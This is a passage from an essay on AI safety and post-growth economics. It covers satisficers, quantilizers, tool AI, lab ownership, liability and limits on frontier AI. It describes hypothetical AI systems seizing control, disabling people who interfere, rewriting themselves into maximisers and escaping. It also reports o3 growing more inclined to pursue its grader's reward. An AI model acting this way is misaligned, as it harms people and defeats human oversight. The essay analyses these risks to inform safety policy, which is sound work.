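- **The system is content once its expected result reaches a target.** It then has no reason to prefer a modest plan to an extreme one. If the target is nine paperclips, a one-in-a-billion chance of making ten billion paperclips is good enough, because the expected number is ten.
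- **The system wants to be as sure as possible of reaching the target.** It then always has more to do. It might count its paperclips forever, or disable anyone who could interfere. If negotiating with governments has a 95% chance of meeting the thresholds and seizing control has a 99% chance, this system seizes control.

A satisficer may even have a reason to turn itself into a maximiser. In an example from the discussion under Armstrong's essay, Sally is on a game show and wants an expected prize of at least nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she can refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5, which is too low. If she first makes herself into a maximiser, she will hold out for ten if she wins, which raises her expected prize to 9 and meets her target.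 An AI system that can rewrite its own program, or build other systems, might do the same.

O'Neill and colleagues could reply that they want several thresholds, not one. Armstrong's answer is that a programmer can combine them. If U₁ has to exceed N₁ and U₂ has to exceed N₂, the system only needs to keep the smaller of the two margins above zero:

min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂) > 0

The Doughnut is also a single target, with all the same problems, but its long list of conditions probably helps. It has twelve social dimensions and nine planetary boundaries, so it leaves out much less than GDP does. One commenter argued that the more things a system has to keep in order, the harder it is to do so while ruining something that isn't on the list.

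### Choosing among ordinary actions

A quantilizer is a more exact way to make a system hold back. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes this method by its researcher Jessica Taylor. The system works in three steps:

1. It starts from a collection of actions, weighted by how likely a person would be to take each one.
2. It ranks them by how well they serve its goal.
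3. It picks at random from the top fraction q.

If a person would take action a with probability γ(a), the quantilizer takes it with a probability of at most γ(a)/q. So if c(a) is the harm that an action does, and no action does negative harm, then

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) c(a)

The sum on the right is the expected harm from an ordinary person's choice. With q = 0.1, the system picks from the top tenth, and its expected harm is at most ten times the ordinary level.

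Suppose a company wants a plan to raise its sales. One ordinary plan in a million would cause a disaster costing $1 billion, and the rest are harmless, so the average plan does $1,000 of harm. In the worst case, all the disastrous plans look excellent for sales and rank in the top tenth. They then make up one in 100,000 of the plans the quantilizer chooses from:

| Who chooses | Chance of disaster, at worst | Expected harm, at worst |
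|---|---|---|
| An ordinary person | 1 in 1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| A quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 |
| A quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 |
| A maximiser | Certain | $1 billion |

The programmer doesn't have to know which plans are dangerous, or even what the danger is. This is the method's great attraction, because the worst failures of AI may be ones nobody has thought of.

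However, the guarantee covers only one choice at a time. If a disaster takes a sequence of five unusual steps, and the system chooses each step separately with q = 0.1, the sequence can be up to 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely as it would be with a person. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they act repeatedly. This is a serious gap because agents that work for hours take thousands of steps.

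*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a trusted collection of actions would come from, and notes that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that use the same method. It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer from a modern language model. A commenter on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

A simpler kind of satisficing already works on language models. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents a method that maximises one main objective, such as helpfulness, while keeping other criteria above set levels, without retraining the model. Because the method still maximises something, it isn't satisficing in O'Neill and colleagues' sense. The paper leaves open whether the method makes models less likely to exploit faults in their reward.

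All these methods give up some performance. A quantilizer is safe because it stays close to what people already do, so it would help little with a task at which nearly every human plan fails. A company that used one would compete with companies that sell the best plan their systems can find. This competitive disadvantage is a good reason for a safety standard that binds everyone.

### Tools instead of agents

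People use tool AI for a set task, while agentic AI decides and acts on its own. O'Neill and colleagues prefer tools, following the social critic Ivan Illich, who called technologies "convivial" if they leave the user in control. Their example of a useful tool is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. At the other extreme, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money and buy their own computing power, according to Axios.

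The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a general-purpose version of tool AI called "scientist AI". It would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with honest estimates of its uncertainty. It would have no goals of its own, and therefore no reason to resist being switched off or to deceive its developers. It would also supervise agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

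Scientist AI would deal with loss of control more directly than any change in the economy. It would do less to prevent misuse, because someone can ask a tool for a dangerous plan and then carry it out. A tool is also easy to turn into an agent. A short program can prompt it for the next action, carry out that action, send back the result and repeat. Scientist AI would therefore stay safe only if its owners stopped people from using it in this way.

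Commercial demand makes that difficult. Suppose an accountant costs $50 an hour and takes ten hours to prepare a set of accounts. A tool that halves the time saves the employer $250. An agent that does everything except one hour of checking saves $450, so the employer would pay up to $200 more for it. The employer could save another $50 by skipping the check. As agents become more reliable, skipping the check becomes more tempting, and people get less practice at catching the agents' mistakes.

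A company in a post-growth economy would feel some of the same temptation, since it would also want to save nine hours of dull work. O'Neill and colleagues want AI to take over repetitive and dangerous jobs, and an agent can often do this better than a tool. A more practical rule might allow agents for routine work and require a person to approve anything that is hard to reverse. Growing economies already have rules like this, such as letting a pharmacist's computer check a prescription but requiring a qualified person to sign it.

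### Who owns the developers

O'Neill and colleagues suggest turning the leading AI companies into non-profits with collective ownership. The best available test of this is OpenAI, which began as a non-profit in 2015. It needed far more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a company that could take investment. The non-profit controlled this company, and the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, which was a generous limit but still a kind of "enough" for shareholders. Any profit beyond that would go to the non-profit.

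In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left. Although the dispute wasn't clearly about safety, it showed that the board could not use its legal power against the company's investors and employees.

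OpenAI removed the limit on profits in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, a company that has to consider its stated mission as well as its shareholders. It did so because it needed capital, and the Japanese investor SoftBank had made billions of dollars of funding conditional on a restructuring. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors, so it still controls OpenAI on paper, but the company's structure no longer limits the reward for growth.

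Anthropic uses a different safeguard, a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of the board and whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock. According to Fortune's October 2026 account of Anthropic's filing to go public, the seven co-founders hold, through a separate company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They could therefore outvote all other shareholders if those shareholders demanded faster releases. The founders would keep that vote even after giving away 80% of their equity, as each has promised to do.

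This structure should protect Anthropic from impatient shareholders better than an ordinary company's would, but not from rivals, its own need for money, or bad judgment by its founders. It also concentrates a lot of power in seven people whom the public didn't choose. Anthropic and OpenAI have different structures, yet both have raced and accepted short delays. Two companies are weak evidence, but their behavior suggests that the market they share matters more than their legal form.

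Worker cooperatives would give employees the vote. In 2023, OpenAI's staff overwhelmingly took the side that was better for the value of their shares, so a cooperative might well have developed AI just as fast. Employees can also favour caution. Nolan (2026) reports that more than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, if that becomes necessary. They lost no money by signing, though, as they would by voting to shelve a profitable model. O'Neill and colleagues add that a cooperative of engineers would not represent the rest of humanity, which also has a stake in AI.

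They therefore also consider a national laboratory, or an international one modelled on CERN, the European particle physics centre. They quote Aschenbrenner, who calls it "an *insane* proposition" to let a start-up develop superintelligence. He is an unexpected ally, because his model with Trammell is the main argument that growth lowers existential risk.

An international laboratory could end the race between its members, since they would share whatever it built. But unlike CERN, an AI laboratory would have to keep its most dangerous work secret and decide who may use it. CERN's members lose nothing by publishing its results, because the particles it studies have almost no military or commercial value. An AI laboratory would also cost far more than CERN, whose budget is about $1.5 billion a year. The large cloud companies expected to issue about 200 times that amount in AI-related bonds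 in 2026. If the United States or China stayed out, the laboratory would become one more competitor. Public ownership can also be very dangerous without outside scrutiny, as the Soviet weapons programme showed.

Some proposals would share AI profits with the public without changing who controls AI companies. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a national Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI companies and other businesses and pay the returns to every American, according to the cryptocurrency news site Brave New Coin. The plan depends on AI producing growth. It could reduce inequality, but it would also give every citizen a financial reason to want AI companies to expand.

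O'Neill and colleagues propose governing AI as a global commons through many overlapping institutions, as the political economist Elinor Ostrom recommended for complex shared resources. Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that communities had managed well for generations. In the successful cases, users could see what others were taking and punish cheats lightly at first. AI would need far better monitoring than those communities did, because training runs are much easier to hide than grazing livestock and the harm from a single serious breach might be irreversible.

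### Liability and joint limits

Some proposals would change the rules rather than the goals or ownership of AI. One is to hold developers liable for harm, but a company can't pay more than it is worth. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has suggested that when a small accident reveals that a much larger one was possible, courts should add damages for the larger risk. Suppose an AI agent's escape does $10 million of damage and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $50 trillion catastrophe. A developer worth $1 trillion could not have paid the other $49 trillion, so a court would add a thousandth of that, $49 billion, to the damages for the escape.

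Such a rule could make a developer take the risk of extinction seriously while it still has something to lose. Its weak point is the one-in-a-thousand figure, because a court would have to settle on a single estimate and AI experts disagree about such chances by factors of a hundred or more. The rule also applies only after a warning accident.

Joint limits would take effect earlier. On November 30, 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed two principles. The first is that there should be, in OpenAI's words, "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". The second is that developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman don't oppose growth. They call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and present shared rules as a way to stop careful companies from falling behind.

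Altman and Brockman suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. If a model gives the correct next piece of text an average log probability of −L, then L is called the loss, and

perplexity = e^L

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI tests its models on its private code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. These figures correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. The limits would therefore have to be very precise, because a small improvement in the score can accompany a large change in what a model can do.

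OpenAI published these figures even though doing so helped its competitors. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for tracking progress. He quotes a reader who prefers it to a limit on computing power alone, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He shared Anthropic's figures and offered to work on common measures, but thinks loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Each company tests on different code, so the numbers aren't comparable. Loss also doesn't measure anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. By Anthropic's estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but o1 scores 142.5 on an index of capabilities and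 GPT-4o scores 127.

A limit on loss would therefore encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". The experiments on reward-seeking support this worry, since o3 became much more inclined to do what its grader would reward as this training went on. A badly chosen limit could make models less trustworthy while slowing their improvement.

A fixed limit on perplexity might not slow the leading AI companies much. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that downloadable models with the same perplexity improve about half as fast as the best downloadable models, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the leading companies are similar, progress that now takes a year would take about two under a fixed limit. Ivanov doubts that the result carries over neatly. Companies that could no longer lower perplexity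 would also put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

The larger gap is enforcement. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes thinks the proposal amounts to no limits. Kaplan's reply goes further by including outside evaluators who work inside the companies. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back their products may be breaking it unless a government gives permission.

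There are also reasons to doubt the companies' commitment. In April, critics of OpenAI's policy ideas pointed to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for rules the AI industry favors. Brockman has been its biggest donor, according to Fortune (2026). Yet one of these critics, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, praised OpenAI's suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. Voluntary steps have been small so far. Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

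### A legal ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to a November article in the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it.

The bill and OpenAI's proposal differ mainly in where they place the burden of proof. Under OpenAI's joint limits, developers may continue until they reach a threshold, then judge together whether their safeguards are good enough. The bill would make them stop now and put a public authority in charge. This would remove the race between American companies, which a voluntary agreement might only slow.

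Reason objects that the list of precursor traits is broad enough to cover AI that people already use. A narrower law would avoid this, and Casar has since said that banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress. But such a ban is hard to define when AI already writes much of the code at AI companies. The bill also can't bind China. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies continued, the ban would delay the danger only until the Chinese companies caught up, and would then leave the decisions to China.

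Governments in market economies have banned profitable products before, including leaded petrol, asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and those economies kept growing. But companies could sell substitutes for these products. Superintelligence has no obvious substitute, and investors have already paid for the growth they expect from it.

### Whether post-growth is feasible and fair

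The most prominent recent plan for a post-growth economy is the "roadmap for eradicating poverty beyond growth", which UN agencies, academics and other policymakers launched in June 2026. It isn't about AI. Its signatories include the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Thomas Piketty, Jayati Ghosh and Kate Raworth, and the UN's expert on extreme poverty, Olivier De Schutter. They argue that what matters is what kind of economies people build and whom those economies serve, not whether growth continues.

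spiked's *The dystopia of a world without growth* (2026), a hostile essay by the economist Phil Mullan, calls the roadmap "extremely vague" about how to get there. Mullan also argues that poor countries can't reach a middle-class standard of living without more mines, homes, hospitals and factories. He then makes a claim that would trouble critics of growth more, if it were true. In his view, Western governments and companies talk about growth but have largely given up on it, as their regulations and climate targets show. The huge investment in AI is strong evidence against him, at least in that industry.

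The objection about poor countries would be decisive if post-growth were meant for them as well as for rich countries. In rounded figures, 1.2 billion people in rich countries produce $50,000 each and 7 billion people elsewhere produce $7,000 each, for a world total of $109 trillion. If rich countries cut their output by a fifth and everyone else doubled theirs, the total would rise by about a third, to $146 trillion. A fair version of post-growth would still need a larger world economy, so it would not end the environmental problem of growth.

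It is less clear whether poor countries could double their output while their richest customers were buying less. Many depend on exports, tourism and money from relatives abroad, and have debts in dollars. They could lose heavily unless rich countries also cancelled debts and transferred technology. Voters in rich countries, having just accepted lower incomes, would have to approve these measures too. Pausing AI raises a similar problem of fairness, because people without a doctor or a good school may have the most to gain from AI.

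O'Neill and colleagues hope AI could help run a different economy. Critics of central planning have long argued that no planner could do all the necessary calculations, but an AGI perhaps could. People would then debate and vote on the options it offered. But a planner also needs true information, and people have reasons to distort it, as the officials in Uzbekistan did when they reported cotton that didn't exist. The plan also depends on AGI already existing, so it can't make the development of AGI safer.

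### Whether it could come in time

Critics argue against degrowth and an AI pause in much the same way, saying that economic growth and AI development do a lot of good and that stopping them is impossible anyway. Some people who favour degrowth therefore find it inconsistent that many who worry about AI argue seriously for a pause but dismiss degrowth without studying it. This is a fair criticism of the debate, because an argument that dismisses one proposal too quickly may also dismiss the other too quickly.

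Someone can consistently think that only one of them, a pause in AI or degrowth, is feasible. A pause has to bind a handful of companies and the few suppliers of advanced chips, while degrowth has to change what a billion people buy, how they work and how their governments pay for pensions. But degrowth can succeed in part. If countries responsible for half of the world's emissions cut theirs by half, the total falls by a quarter. If one of two leading AI developers stops, the other may still build the dangerous system, and the world may gain only a few months.

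The time it would take is a strong argument against post-growth as a response to the most advanced AI. O'Neill and colleagues cite a forecast from the website Metaculus that, as of April 2026, the first general AI system would arrive in 2032. The European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law, and the Act changed the rules for only one technology, without changing the goals of the economy. Rebuilding pensions, taxes, company ownership and trade around a different goal would probably take decades, even with a level of public support that no post-growth party has yet won.

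A government could make some of these changes sooner, such as moving pensions away from investment returns, funding job-sharing schemes like those many European countries used during the Covid-19 pandemic, or setting its budget on the assumption that AI will add nothing to growth. Each would make a pause in AI development cheaper, and a government that still wanted growth could adopt them as insurance.
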